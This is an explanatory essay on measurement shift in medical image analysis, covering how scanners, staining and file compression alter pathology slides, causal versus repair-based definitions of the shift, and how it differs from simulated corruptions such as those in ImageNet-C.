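# Measurement shift and common corruptions: why changes of instrument and staining need their own category of distribution shift

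## How an image is made before a model sees it

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is used on. Measurement shift is the kind that comes from how the images were recorded, not from what they show. A new scanner or a new batch of dye can cause it. Papers on medical imaging mostly call it acquisition shift.

The same glass slide can produce different images on different scanners. Pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue, increasingly read their slides on a screen. A slide scanner photographs the whole tissue section at high magnification and stores the result as a whole-slide image. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) scanned 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital with five scanners. Two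 were the same Hamamatsu model, and their images look alike to the eye. The colours differ visibly between a Grundium scanner and a Philips one, although the tissue, dye and glass are the same.

Pathologists can usually work with such differences. In a 2019 comparison, *Detection of breast cancer lymph node metastases in frozen sections*, two experts looked for tumour in 152 slides, once on images from a cheap miniature scanner and once on images from a standard one. They found 91% of the metastases with the miniature scanner and 94% with the standard one, but the sample was too small to tell whether this difference was due to chance. Diagnoses made on a screen also closely match those made through a microscope. *Diagnostic concordance and discordance in digital pathology* pools 24 comparisons and reports 98.3% agreement, counting clinically insignificant variations as agreement. This may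 be partly because diagnosis depends more on structure than on colour. According to *Structure over color*, pathologists trained on black-and-white pictures for much of the twentieth century.

Software is less dependable when the scanner changes. Thiringer and colleagues found that the probabilities computed for the same slide varied, often systematically, with the scanner. Some models are more consistent. MSIntuit, a program that screens bowel cancer slides for a genetic defect called microsatellite instability, produced almost the same scores on two scanners. Its developers report a correlation of 0.98 in *Validation of MSIntuit as an AI-based pre-screening tool for MSI detection*, compared with only 0.82 and 0.70 for two of the alternative methods they ran on the same slides.

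### From tissue to file

Tissue starts to decay once it loses its blood supply, so a laboratory first fixes it, usually in a formaldehyde solution that links the proteins together and holds the cells in shape. *Decoding (digital) histopathology* (Dammak, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) traces the route from fixation to the finished image. Too little fixation distorts the cells, and *Stain Normalization of Histopathological Images Based on Deep Learning* notes that too much can change how they later take up dye. The right time depends on the size of the specimen, so even two careful laboratories will not fix every specimen for the same number of hours.

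Technicians then embed the tissue in paraffin wax and cut thin sections with a blade called a microtome. Each laboratory chooses its own thickness, generally between 2 and 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). *Impact of Tissue Thickness on Computational Quantification of Features* (Shah, Polónia and colleagues, 2025) tested how much that choice matters. One technician cut thyroid tissue from 16 patients at eight thicknesses on one microtome, and the laboratory stained all the slides in one batch and scanned them on one machine. Thicker sections came out darker. The measured area of the cell nuclei also grew with thickness up to 4 micrometres, probably because a thicker section is more likely to contain a nucleus at its widest point. A program would therefore measure larger nuclei in slides from a laboratory that cuts at 4 micrometres than in slides from one that cuts at 2, even if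 the patients did not differ.

An unstained section is nearly transparent, so laboratories routinely stain it with H&E. Hematoxylin colours the nuclei blue-purple, and eosin colours most of the rest pink. The balance between the two is partly a matter of taste. Some pathologists like a darker background and others a clean one with sharp nuclei, and *Virtual Evaluation of Hematoxylin & Eosin via Digital Pathology Survey (VEED) Project* reports that the field still has no universally accepted objective standard for an adequate H&E stain. Results also vary when a laboratory keeps to one recipe. Dunn, Brettle and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative assessment of H&E staining for pathology*, replaced the tissue with a uniform film that absorbs the dyes, and ran it through three staining machines of the same model with identical protocols. At one point in time, the amount of dye varied by 8% across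 the machines (the standard deviation as a share of the mean). Over five working days, it varied by 23 to 30% within each machine. Some of this variation came from the film itself, since slides stained together in one machine already differed by 6 to 9%, but most of the five-day variation came from changes over time.

After a technician has glued a thin cover over the tissue, the slide goes into a scanner. In *Technical Performance Assessment of Digital Pathology Whole Slide Imaging Devices* (2016), the FDA, the US medical regulator, asks manufacturers to describe the scanner's lamp, the lenses, the mechanism that moves the slide, the light sensor, the processing software, the program that stitches partial images together and the file format. The lamp's brightness and spectrum can drift even within a single scanner, and the FDA asks how much drift to expect while the machine scans one slide,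 over a working day and over the life of the device.

The lenses and sensor together determine how much tissue each pixel covers. A scanner's stated magnification is a poor guide to this. In *Enhancing liver fibrosis measurement*, slides from all four patient groups were digitised at a nominal 20×, but a pixel covered 0.453 micrometres on the Hamamatsu scanner, 0.495 on the Aperio and 0.500 on the Leica. A nucleus therefore fills about a fifth more pixels on the Hamamatsu than on the Leica. Software can rescale the images to a common pixel size, as Thiringer and colleagues did, but it cannot restore detail that the lens failed to resolve. Dammak and colleagues warn that two images with the same pixel size can differ in sharpness because one lens gathers light over a wider angle than the other.

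Software converts the sensor's electrical readings into colours. According to *Color standardization and optimization in whole slide imaging*, every manufacturer has its own proprietary method, and colours differ even between models from one company. *Automatic grading of HER2 immunohistochemical whole-slide images* describes three scanners used on a different stain, which turns a tumour protein brown. One scanner gives a warm tone and tends to saturate the strongest brown, another gives a colder tone and suppresses the strongest brown, and the third is neutral with more background noise. These differences generally don't disturb pathologists.

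The effects of scanner and stain are hard to tell apart in the finished image. In *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) analysed a collection in which the same tissues had gone through 11 staining recipes and seven slide scanners. The angle between the two dye colours, a measure of how distinct they look, depended more on the recipe than on the scanner, but the apparent strength of each dye varied slightly more between scanners than between recipes. A nucleus may therefore look pale because the hematoxylin is weak or because the slide was scanned on a different machine.

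Finally, the scanner saves the image as a file. One large slide can exceed 100,000 by 100,000 pixels and 10 gigabytes, so scanners compress the image, often with JPEG, which saves space by discarding fine detail. A quality setting determines how much detail is lost. Sultana, Condorovici and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pre-analytical reporting in AI-assisted cervical cytology* that researchers may compress the image again when they cut it into pieces for a model. They also reviewed the documentation of 28 datasets of cervical cell images. About 61% of the datasets had no stated file format, and only 7% had a description of the staining detailed enough to follow. These gaps make it hard to work out why a model fails on such data.

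*Color Management in Digital Pathology* (Revie, Shires and colleagues, 2014) adds the computer display to the things that determine the colour a pathologist sees. The display doesn't affect a model, which reads the numbers in the file, but everything before the display does.

### Photographs and mammograms

An ordinary photograph involves no tissue preparation, but the later steps are similar. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) divides them into receiving light, converting it to an electrical signal, processing the signal and writing the image. Three settings control the exposure. ISO is the sensitivity of the sensor, and a high value brings noise. A slow shutter lets in more light but blurs whatever moves. The aperture is the opening of the lens, and a wide one also lets in more light but leaves less of the scene in focus. Different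 combinations of these settings can produce the same correct brightness but different pictures, such as one with grain and another with a soft background.

The camera's software then processes the raw readings. *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images* (Oala, Aversa and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual sequence. In most cameras each pixel measures only red, green or blue, so the software estimates the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels. It then corrects for the tint of the lighting (white balance), sharpens edges, removes noise and adjusts the brightness curve. Two cameras, or one camera before and after a software update, can do all of this correctly and still produce different pixel values for the same scene.

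To take a mammogram, a radiographer presses the breast flat between two plates, and a detector underneath records how much X-ray radiation gets through at each point. The voltage of the X-ray tube and the metals in the tube and its filter determine the energy of the rays, which affects the contrast between fat and glandular tissue. Some detectors turn X-rays directly into electric charge, while others turn them into light first. Software then converts the readings into the image a radiologist looks at, and manufacturers differ in how strongly they enhance edges and even out contrast. Hospitals often keep only this processed image, in which case a model's input depends on the manufacturer's choices as well as the patient's anatomy.

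### What a model does with the image

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to the known answers for a set of examples, called the training data. Developers then check the model on test data that they kept out of training. If the training and test images come from the same scanner, a good result is weak evidence that the model will work well on images from any other scanner.

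Whole-slide images are too large for a model to take in at once, so researchers cut them into small tiles. Instead of training a network on the tiles from scratch, most now use a pathology foundation model, a large network that a company or institute has already trained on tissue images, in some cases from more than a million slides. It converts each tile into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image (between 512 and 2,560 numbers in the models Thiringer and colleagues tested). The network treats images with similar embeddings as similar. A much smaller model then learns to predict an answer, such as the grade of a tumour, from the embeddings, while the foundation model stays unchanged. This takes far less data and computing, but if the embeddings carry traces of the scanner, every small model built on them receives those traces in its input.

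The output is typically a score between 0 and 1, offered as a probability. To act on it, a hospital needs a decision threshold, the score above which it flags a case. Researchers, on the other hand, most often judge a model by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 1 means a perfect ordering and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve. Only the order of the scores counts, so it is possible for the AUC to stay put while the decisions change. Here are six invented slides on two scanners:

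| Slide | High-grade tumour? | Score, scanner A | Score, scanner B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 2 | yes | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| 3 | no | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 4 | yes | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 5 | no | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 6 | no | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The slides rank in the same order in both columns. The high-grade slide scores higher in eight of the nine pairs that match a high-grade slide with one that is not high-grade, so the AUC is 0.89 on either scanner. At a threshold of 0.5, though, the model flags three slides from scanner A and one from scanner B, and it misses two high-grade tumours on scanner B compared with one on scanner A.

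Calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, has worsened. The scores from scanner A add up to 3.0, which matches the three patients who have a high-grade tumour, but those from scanner B add up to just under 2. Lowering the threshold for scanner B to 0.3 would flag the same three slides as before, but somebody would first have to notice the problem, and the AUC doesn't reveal it. Thiringer and colleagues saw this pattern in real models, where the AUC was largely similar across the five scanners but the probabilities were poorly calibrated.

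### Damaged images, different instruments, different patients

Some images are damaged because the tissue folded over, an air bubble got under the cover glass, or the scanner missed the focus. Dammak and colleagues observe that a pathologist can usually ask for a new section, whereas an algorithm has to use the image it is given. To test models against damage, researchers commonly use software to add noise, blur or compression to finished images. These simulated defects are called common corruptions. They are easy to produce, but Oala and colleagues object that they need not resemble anything a camera would produce. Noise added to a finished image skips the colour correction and sharpening that sensor noise goes through before the file is saved.

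A change of instrument need not make an image defective. The Grundium and Philips images of one slide may both be fit for diagnosis, and neither is a corrupted copy of the other. The boundary between ordinary variation and damage is not perfectly sharp, since an ordinary choice of section thickness can lead to a defect. Shah and colleagues found that thick sections also scan with more blur, probably because they interfere with automatic focus.

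The patients can also differ. Population shift is a change in who or what is being imaged, for example in age or ancestry. Prevalence shift is a change in how common the condition is. For example, a specialist cancer centre sees far more tumours per hundred slides than a screening programme does. Either shift can upset a model's calibration even when every machine stays the same. In *The accuracy–utility gap*, Battiato, Montoya Silva and colleagues (2026) therefore ask for two separate kinds of evidence: validation across the intended scanners and file settings for the image, and data representative of the intended population for the model.

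When a model is moved from one hospital to another, the scanners, staining practices and patients tend to change together, so a drop in its performance could come from any of them. This is called confounding, when causes vary together and their effects can't be told apart. A rescan study avoids this problem by digitising the same physical slides on several scanners, so that only the scanner varies and the patients, tissue and stain stay the same.

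## What theory says about instruments, patients and damaged images

Researchers have defined measurement shift in two ways. One definition is based on cause, and covers changes in how something is recorded but not in the thing itself. The other is based on repair, and covers shifts after which a model would work again if it could extract the same features from the new images as it did from the old ones. Both definitions include an ordinary change of scanner, but they differ on some other cases. Both also include simulated noise and blur, which is awkward.

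### A definition by cause

Amos Storkey (2009) begins the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* with the example of a camera company that has written pattern-recognition software for its own cameras and now wants to sell it for other cameras. He lists several ways that training data and later data can differ, including a change in the measurement system, which he calls domain shift.

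In the formal version, the observed data are x = f(x₀), where x₀ is an unobserved quantity and the function f can differ between training and use. The label depends on x₀ in the same way in both settings, but the relation between x and the label changes whenever f does. Storkey's example is gamma correction, a curve that cameras apply to brightness values. Two photographs of similar scenes may differ only because the cameras use different curves, and software can estimate the correction by matching the distributions of pixel values.

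Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, applied this idea to patients. They write X for the image, Y for whatever the model should predict and Z for the patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly. The image is an imperfect measurement of the anatomy, so an arrow runs from Z to X. P(X∣Z) is the probability of each possible image given a certain anatomy. For a pathology slide, it would reflect every step from fixation to file compression. P(Z) is how common each anatomy is among patients.

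The position of Y depends on the task. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label would have come out differently if somebody had digitally edited the image first. A radiologist's outline of a brain tumour would have, because the radiologist draws it on the scan. The image therefore causes the label, and the arrows run Z → X → Y. A biopsy result for a mole would not have changed. The disease that it reveals is a cause of the mole's appearance, so the arrows run Y → Z → X. Multiplying the probabilities in the order of the arrows gives two formulas:

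Label taken from the image: P(X, Y, Z) = P(Z) · P(X∣Z) · P(Y∣X)

Label behind the image: P(X, Y, Z) = P(Y) · P(Z∣Y) · P(X∣Z)

Any one of these factors can change while the others stay the same, which gives five kinds of shift:

| Shift | What changes | Factor | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition shift | how anatomy becomes an image | P(X∣Z) | scanner, resolution, contrast, protocol |
| Population shift | which anatomies occur | P(Z) | age, sex, diet, genetics |
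| Manifestation shift | how a disease shows in the anatomy | P(Z∣Y) | a disease that takes a different physical form |
| Annotation shift | how people label a given image | P(Y∣X) | labelling rules, annotators' experience |
| Prevalence shift | how common each label is | P(Y) | ratio of patients to healthy controls |

P(X∣Z) is the only factor in both formulas, so acquisition shift can affect either kind of task. The category also covers more than the machine. *RadEdit* (2023), which uses this classification to test medical models, counts markings on the image and the patient's position as part of acquisition.

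Several factors can change together. Castro and colleagues imagine a model that outlines brain tumours, trained on research scans from a strong 3-tesla scanner, mostly of older patients. A hospital then uses the model on scans from ordinary 1.5-tesla machines. The change in image quality is an acquisition shift. The change in age is a population shift, because age affects the size and look of the brain and the mix of tumours.

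The factors are separated because each calls for a different response. Population shift is the mildest in this scheme, because a model trained on one population remains valid for another if it is flexible enough and its training data covered the kinds of patient it will be used on. Researchers can correct prevalence shift if they know the new rate of disease. Annotation shift may require experts to relabel the data. For acquisition shift, researchers usually try to make the images more alike, for instance by resampling them to one resolution and normalising their brightness.

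### A definition by repair

Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2021), in *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*, start from a similar setup. They write X = m_E(L), where L is the underlying content of the scene, E is the environment and m_E is the process that turns the content into an image X in that environment. A feature extractor g produces an embedding of the image, and a classifier h turns the embedding into an answer.

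When the environment changes, the old extractor produces different numbers for the same content, and h receives input it has not learned to use. Eastwood and colleagues call the change a measurement shift if restoring the old features is enough to restore performance. Ideally, a new extractor would give the same output for every L as the old one did:

g_new(m_new(L)) = g_old(m_old(L))

The classifier then needs no change. In their simplest example, L is either −1 or 1 and the label is L itself. The instrument adds random noise of up to half a unit either way, plus an offset. With an offset of 0, readings below zero belong to class −1 and readings above zero belong to class 1. With an offset of 2, all readings are positive, so the same rule puts everything in class 1. Subtracting 2 from each reading makes the rule work again.

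Other shifts do require new features. In Office-31, a collection of office objects photographed in different settings, desk chairs look so different between settings that the concept itself has changed. In VisDA-C, a model learns from computer-generated objects and must then recognise real ones. The training class "person" contains only two synthetic figures, so a model can learn their peculiarities instead of what people generally look like, and recovering those features would not help it recognise people in photographs.

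The two definitions can disagree when a new scanner has lower resolution than the old one. Suppose two kinds of nucleus differ only in fine texture, and the new scanner turns both into the same pixels. Under the definition based on cause, this is clearly an acquisition shift, and Castro and colleagues list resolution among their examples. Under the definition based on repair, it is unclear whether the shift qualifies. Restoring the old features would require an extractor that gives two different outputs for one input, which no function can do. If the definition requires restoration to be possible, the shift doesn't qualify. If it only requires that restored features would be good enough, the shift qualifies even though nobody can repair it.

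Even a shift that loses no information may be hard to undo. Eastwood and colleagues describe data that form a round, symmetrical cloud, in which each point's label depends on its horizontal position. A new instrument rotates the cloud. Rotating it back would solve the problem, but the cloud looks the same at every angle, so no one can tell from unlabelled data how far to turn it.

Researchers also disagree about whether weather and lighting belong in this category. Eastwood and colleagues count both as measurement shift when they cause a self-driving car to make errors, since the cars and pedestrians are still the same. Storkey also includes a camera that moves from a well-lit place to a badly lit one. But fog is in front of the camera, and the camera records it correctly. Whether fog belongs to the measurement depends on what is being measured, because fog interferes with recognising cars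 but is part of what a program must detect to estimate visibility. If measurement covers only the instrument, it includes the lamp inside a slide scanner but not fog.

The definition by repair is hard to apply in practice because a hospital cannot know in advance whether restoration will work. Eastwood and colleagues suggest relying on background knowledge. They think it reasonable to expect a measurement shift if a new hospital uses different imaging and staining but its patients have a similar rate of cancer. That is a judgement about causes, so in practice their definition depends on the causal one.

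### Corruptions as a kind of measurement shift

Eastwood and colleagues say that common corruptions are one type of measurement shift. Low light often causes random noise, a badly focused camera can cause blur, and daylight can change brightness. Another corruption, scattered pixels of the wrong colour, imitates errors in the stored bits. Eastwood's team tests its repair method on slides from different hospitals and on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs that software has damaged in 19 ways.

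The causal definition gives the same result. Corruption software turns a finished image X into a new image X′ = c(X) and leaves the patients, the disease and the labels unchanged. It changes only the relation between the anatomy and the image that the model receives, and Castro and colleagues define such a change as an acquisition shift. The objection is therefore correct as a matter of definition, and anyone who argues for treating instruments separately has to accept it.

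Not every measurement shift is a common corruption. Eastwood and colleagues point to Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node slides from five hospitals, and argue that no simple transformation such as noise or blur describes the differences between the hospitals' slides. They add that common corruptions rarely depend on what the image contains. Brightening, for example, changes all pixels in the same way, whereas extra hematoxylin changes some more than others because it binds mainly to nuclei. They conclude that measurement shift is the larger category and deserves its own name.

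They describe Camelyon17 as a measurement shift, even though they attribute its differences to staining, image acquisition and patient populations. That fits a definition by repair, as long as restoring the features helps. Under a definition by cause, however, Camelyon17 mixes changes in measurement with changes in patients, so a result on it does not show how much of the problem came from the equipment.

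Corruptions and second instruments also differ in structure. A corruption starts from an existing image, so the arrows form a chain, Z → X → X′. A second scanner starts from the glass slide and never uses the first scanner's file, so its arrows form a fork, X₁ ← Z → X₂. The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, implies that processing an image cannot add information about the tissue. A corrupted image is therefore never more informative about the tissue than its original, but a second scan can be more informative than the first because it measures the slide again.

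### Sorting by statistics and sorting by cause

Machine-learning researchers often classify shifts by which probabilities change, regardless of the cause. In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y∣X) does not, so the mix of images differs but any given image still has the same chance of each label. In label shift, or prevalence shift, P(Y) changes but P(X∣Y) does not. In concept shift, P(Y∣X) itself changes. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) gives the example of a patchy pattern on chest X-rays that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

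A new scanner has no obvious place among the usual categories of distribution shift. Dombrowski and colleagues classify acquisition shift as covariate shift because a change in how anatomy becomes an image affects the input, X. They classify changes in the patient population the same way. On this view, measurement shift is only covariate shift and needs no category of its own.

Covariate shift requires P(Y∣X) to stay the same while P(X) changes, but a new instrument can change P(Y∣X) too. Suppose a certain dark purple nearly always means tumour on one scanner. On a scanner that renders everything darker, healthy nuclei may have that colour, so the same pixel values would indicate a different diagnosis.

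A change of scanner could still count as covariate shift if every image file carries traces of its scanner. No image could then have come from both machines, so one complicated rule could give the right label for each image, and P(Y∣X) would not differ between scanners. But the term is less useful when applied this way, because a standard remedy for covariate shift no longer helps. That remedy gives each training image the weight p_new(x)/p_old(x), so that images typical of the new setting count for more. If the new patients are older, the older patients in the training data can receive extra weight, but the training data contain no images from a new scanner.

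*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) still groups changes of instrument with changes of patient. It lists scanners, protocols and patient populations together as sources of covariate shift. It lists scanners and demographic groups again under conditional shift, a change in P(X∣Y), and population composition under label shift as well. When it organises the more than 82 studies it reviews, however, its types of shift are mostly causes: scanner, protocol, population, pathology and modality (the kind of imaging).

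Two sums over all possible anatomies show what the statistical labels leave out. If the disease affects the image only through the anatomy, then:

P(X) = Σ P(X∣Z) · P(Z)

P(X∣Y) = Σ P(X∣Z) · P(Z∣Y)

The images as a whole can change because the scanner changed P(X∣Z) or because different patients changed P(Z). Similarly, tumours can look different because of the scanner or because the disease takes another form. The statistical scheme records only the change in the images, overall or among tumours, so it cannot separate these causes. Castro and colleagues introduced Z to separate them.

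Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, compared two kinds of alarm for monitoring a working system. One compares the model's scores on new images with its scores on reference images, and the other compares the embeddings of those images. They tested both on mammograms from six scanners, varying the mix of scanners. With 250 new examinations, the alarm based on scores detected only 25% of the acquisition shifts. The alarm based on embeddings detected at least 80%, except when the network that produced the embeddings was untrained. Scores worked better for detecting changes in prevalence.

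Roschewitz and colleagues then built a procedure to identify the type of shift. It estimates the new prevalence, resamples the reference images to match it and checks whether the embeddings still differ. If they do, the procedure reports covariate shift. Distinguishing this from prevalence shift is important because the wrong correction can damage calibration. But the procedure gives the same report for a new scanner as for a new ratio of women to men, so the hospital would still have to find out whether its equipment or its patients had changed.

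Some statistical classifications say more about what a model has to cope with. Ye, Li and colleagues, in *OoD-Bench*, divide shifts into two measurable amounts. Diversity shift comes from features that occur in only one of the two environments. Correlation shift comes from features that occur in both but have a different relation to the label in each. They measure the two roughly as follows, where p and q are the probabilities in the two environments and z is a feature that does not determine the label:

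Diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over features found in only one environment

Correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z)·q(z)) · Σ |p(y∣z) − q(y∣z)| dz, over features found in both, with the sum running over the labels y

Both amounts lie between 0 and 1. Camelyon17 shows mostly diversity shift, as does PACS, a collection in which the same kinds of object appear in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. This grouping helps predict how training methods perform, since most of those that Ye and colleagues tested beat ordinary training on at most one of the two kinds of shift. But it puts a change of stain in the same category as a change of artistic style.

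Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, treat each image as the product of several attributes. One is the label, and another might be the hospital. They study three situations, in which an attribute is correlated with the label in training but not in testing (spurious correlation), some values of an attribute are rare in training (low-data drift), or some values are missing from training (unseen data shift). They assume that the process that turns attributes into images is the same in training and testing, so a new scanner counts as a new value of an attribute rather than a change in the process.

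This seriously challenges the causal definition, because it suggests that P(X∣Z) changes only if one leaves the instrument, such as a scanner, out of the list of variables. But in practice, somebody still has to decide that the scanner is a variable worth recording and keep it separate from the variables that describe the patient.

Other researchers sort shifts by cause from the start. Azizi, Culp and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision*, name demographic, technological and behavioural changes. *MLHOps* (2023), a review of running machine-learning models in healthcare, also treats technology and behaviour as separate sources of shift. Behaviour includes new treatments, payment rules and standards of care. The consensus recommendations in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* make nearly the same division. They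 ask people who document a dataset to describe changes over time in the population, medical practice and how the data were collected, including the devices, sensors and software.

Sorting shifts by cause also has a drawback. Ye and colleagues can estimate their two amounts from any labelled dataset, but identifying the cause of a shift often requires records that nobody kept. Several causes can also occur together. In one of Azizi and colleagues' tests, a model was trained on photographs from an American online dermatology service and tested on photographs from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. Skin cancer was much more common at the clinics, and their labels came from biopsies rather than from a panel of dermatologists. By Castro and colleagues' editing test, the causal direction between image and label had changed too, because the dermatologists had based their labels on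 the images and the laboratories had not.

### A worked example

Suppose a model gives each slide a score. Benign slides average 40 and malignant slides 60, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8. The hospital flags every slide that scores above 50. This threshold is 10 points, or 1.25 standard deviations, from each average, so the hospital flags about 11% of benign slides and 89% of malignant ones.

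A random malignant slide scores an average of 20 points higher than a random benign one, and the difference has a standard deviation of √(8² + 8²), or about 11.3. The malignant slide scores higher 96% of the time, so the AUC is 0.96. If 10% of all slides are malignant, about 48% of the flagged slides will be malignant.

Now three things can happen, one at a time:

| Situation | AUC | Malignant slides flagged | Benign slides flagged | Share of flagged slides that are malignant |
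|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.96 | 89% | 11% | 48% |
| (a) New scanner adds 8 points to every score | 0.96 | 99% | 40% | 21% |
| (b) Independent noise with a standard deviation of 8 | 0.89 | 81% | 19% | 32% |
| (c) Prevalence falls from 10% to 2% | 0.96 | 89% | 11% | 15% |

In (a), the AUC stays the same, but nearly four times as many benign slides exceed the threshold. Raising the threshold to 58 would undo all the harm. In (b), the standard deviation within each group grows to about 11.3 and the groups overlap more. No new threshold can restore the old performance, because the scores now contain less information about the diagnosis. In (c), the model scores each slide as before, and a flagged slide is less likely to be malignant only because fewer malignant slides arrive.

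The example also shows how the effect of a new scanner can be mistaken for a change in prevalence, as Roschewitz and colleagues warn. In (a), the share of all slides that the hospital flags rises from 18% to 46%, as it would have on the old scanner if prevalence had risen to about 45%. Suppose the hospital concludes that prevalence has risen to that level and adjusts the model's probabilities to match. On the old scanner, a score of 50 was equally likely for a benign and a malignant slide, so at a prevalence of 10% it meant a 10% chance of cancer. On the new scanner, a score of 50 corresponds to an old score of 42, so the true chance is about 1%, but the adjusted model would report 45%.

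So the chance of cancer at a score of 50 has changed from 10% to 1%, although the patients are the same. If the score were the model's only input, this would not be covariate shift, which requires the chance of cancer at a given score to stay fixed.

However, the arithmetic does not separate instruments from corruptions, because different causes can have the same effect on the scores. If the model's score rises with brightness, software that brightens every image could add the same 8 points as the scanner in (a). The noise in (b) could come from a grainy sensor or from a program that adds grain to finished files. Any difference between the categories therefore has to lie in something other than the effects on scores that the table describes.

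### Four possible differences

One candidate is the number of things that change. Corruption tests usually alter one property at a time, while a new laboratory may change the stain, sensor, colour conversion and compression setting at once. If the stain and the scanner in the example each add 8 points, each alone raises the share of benign slides flagged from 11% to 40%, but together they raise it to 77%. If one adds 8 points and the other subtracts 8, the two shifts cancel and do no harm, although each would look harmful if tested separately.

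Researchers can combine several corruptions, though, and an update to a scanner's software may change only one step. The number of changes therefore reflects how people usually run these tests and does not separate two kinds of shift. It is still a good reason to be careful about predicting the effect of a new laboratory from single corruptions.

Corruptions and changes of scanner differ more clearly in how they affect image quality. A corrupted copy is never more informative than its original, but a new scanner may produce better or worse images than the old one. A model trained on images from either scanner may fail on images from the other. For example, a model trained on 1.5-tesla brain scans could do worse on 3-tesla scans simply because its training data contained no images like them.

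This difference has exceptions in both directions. A low-resolution scanner does produce worse images, and a slight brightening by software may lose no information, because it is reversible. Poor image quality therefore does not distinguish corruptions from changes of instrument. But a change of instrument can produce an image that shows something the original did not, which a corruption cannot do.

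The instrument can also be correlated with the label in the training data. Hospitals often use portable X-ray machines for patients who are too ill to move. Dombrowski and colleagues cite models that used the markers on portable intensive-care X-rays as a sign of pneumonia, instead of finding the disease in the lungs. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Suppose that half of the training slides are malignant, and that one scanner produced 90% of the malignant slides and 10% of the benign ones. A model that only recognises the scanner would classify 90% of these slides correctly. In a hospital with a single scanner, it would give every slide the same answer.

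A standard corruption test does not link the damage to the label, because the software damages the test images after training and treats all classes alike. Researchers could create such a link deliberately. One experiment that Dombrowski and colleagues describe added small red squares or curved lines to the training images of one class only. With real equipment, the link can arise without anyone intending it.

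The two definitions also disagree when a model has learned a shortcut. Under the definition based on cause, a change from portable to fixed X-ray machines is an acquisition shift, whatever the model has learned. Under the definition based on repair, it may not be a measurement shift if the model relies on detecting portable machines, because restoring the old features would bring that detector back. Eastwood and colleagues explicitly exclude shifts that expose such shortcuts. Wiles and colleagues' scheme describes the problem more directly than either definition, as a spurious correlation between the label and another attribute.

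The last candidate is the kind of harm. A new scanner may leave accuracy or the AUC almost unchanged and still ruin calibration, as in case (a) and in Thiringer and colleagues' rescans. Corruption tests have mostly drawn attention to lost accuracy, but corruptions harm calibration too. On CIFAR-10-C, Eastwood and colleagues' unrepaired model fell from 95% to 58% accuracy, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 2 to 28 percentage points. Simple brightening can also move scores without reordering them, so researchers cannot identify the cause of a shift from poor calibration. They could detect poor calibration just as well with a corruption test as with a rescan study, provided that they measure calibration as well as accuracy.

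## Tests with simulated corruptions

Most tests with simulated damage follow the design of ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 object classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich used software to damage the photographs that developers keep out of training, then measured how often a network still named the object correctly.

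### How ImageNet-C works

The software applies 15 kinds of damage:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot and impulse noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each of the 15 corruptions has five levels of severity, which makes 75 damaged versions of every photograph. Some corruptions imitate effects that arise in the camera, such as shot noise, which occurs because light comes in discrete particles. Others imitate something in front of the camera, such as snow or fog.

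Some corruptions are harder than others, since fog usually hides more of an object than a change in brightness does. To make them comparable, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an early neural network. If E(s,c) is the share of images that a network gets wrong under corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is:

CE(c) = Σ E(s,c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s,c), with both sums over the five severities

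The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a later, widely used network, scores 76.7, so it makes about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet.

ResNet-50 also makes fewer errors on undamaged photographs (23.9% against 43.5%), so a lower mCE need not mean that it copes better with damage. A relative version of the score counts only the errors that the damage adds:

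Relative CE(c) = Σ [E(s,c) − E(clean)] / Σ [E_AlexNet(s,c) − E_AlexNet(clean)]

On this measure ResNet-50 scores 105, slightly worse than AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that years of better network designs had made models more accurate but hardly any more robust. Networks with similar accuracy on clean images can also score differently on the two measures. DenseNet-121 makes a few more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images, but its relative score is better, at 92.8.

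Researchers are not supposed to train a network on the 15 corruptions, because it could learn those particular kinds of damage and look more robust than it is. They may train on other distortions, and Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions for development. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to find out how networks handle kinds of low-quality images they were not trained on, and expected that progress on so many different corruptions would indicate general robustness. They did not set out to predict what happens when one good camera replaces another.

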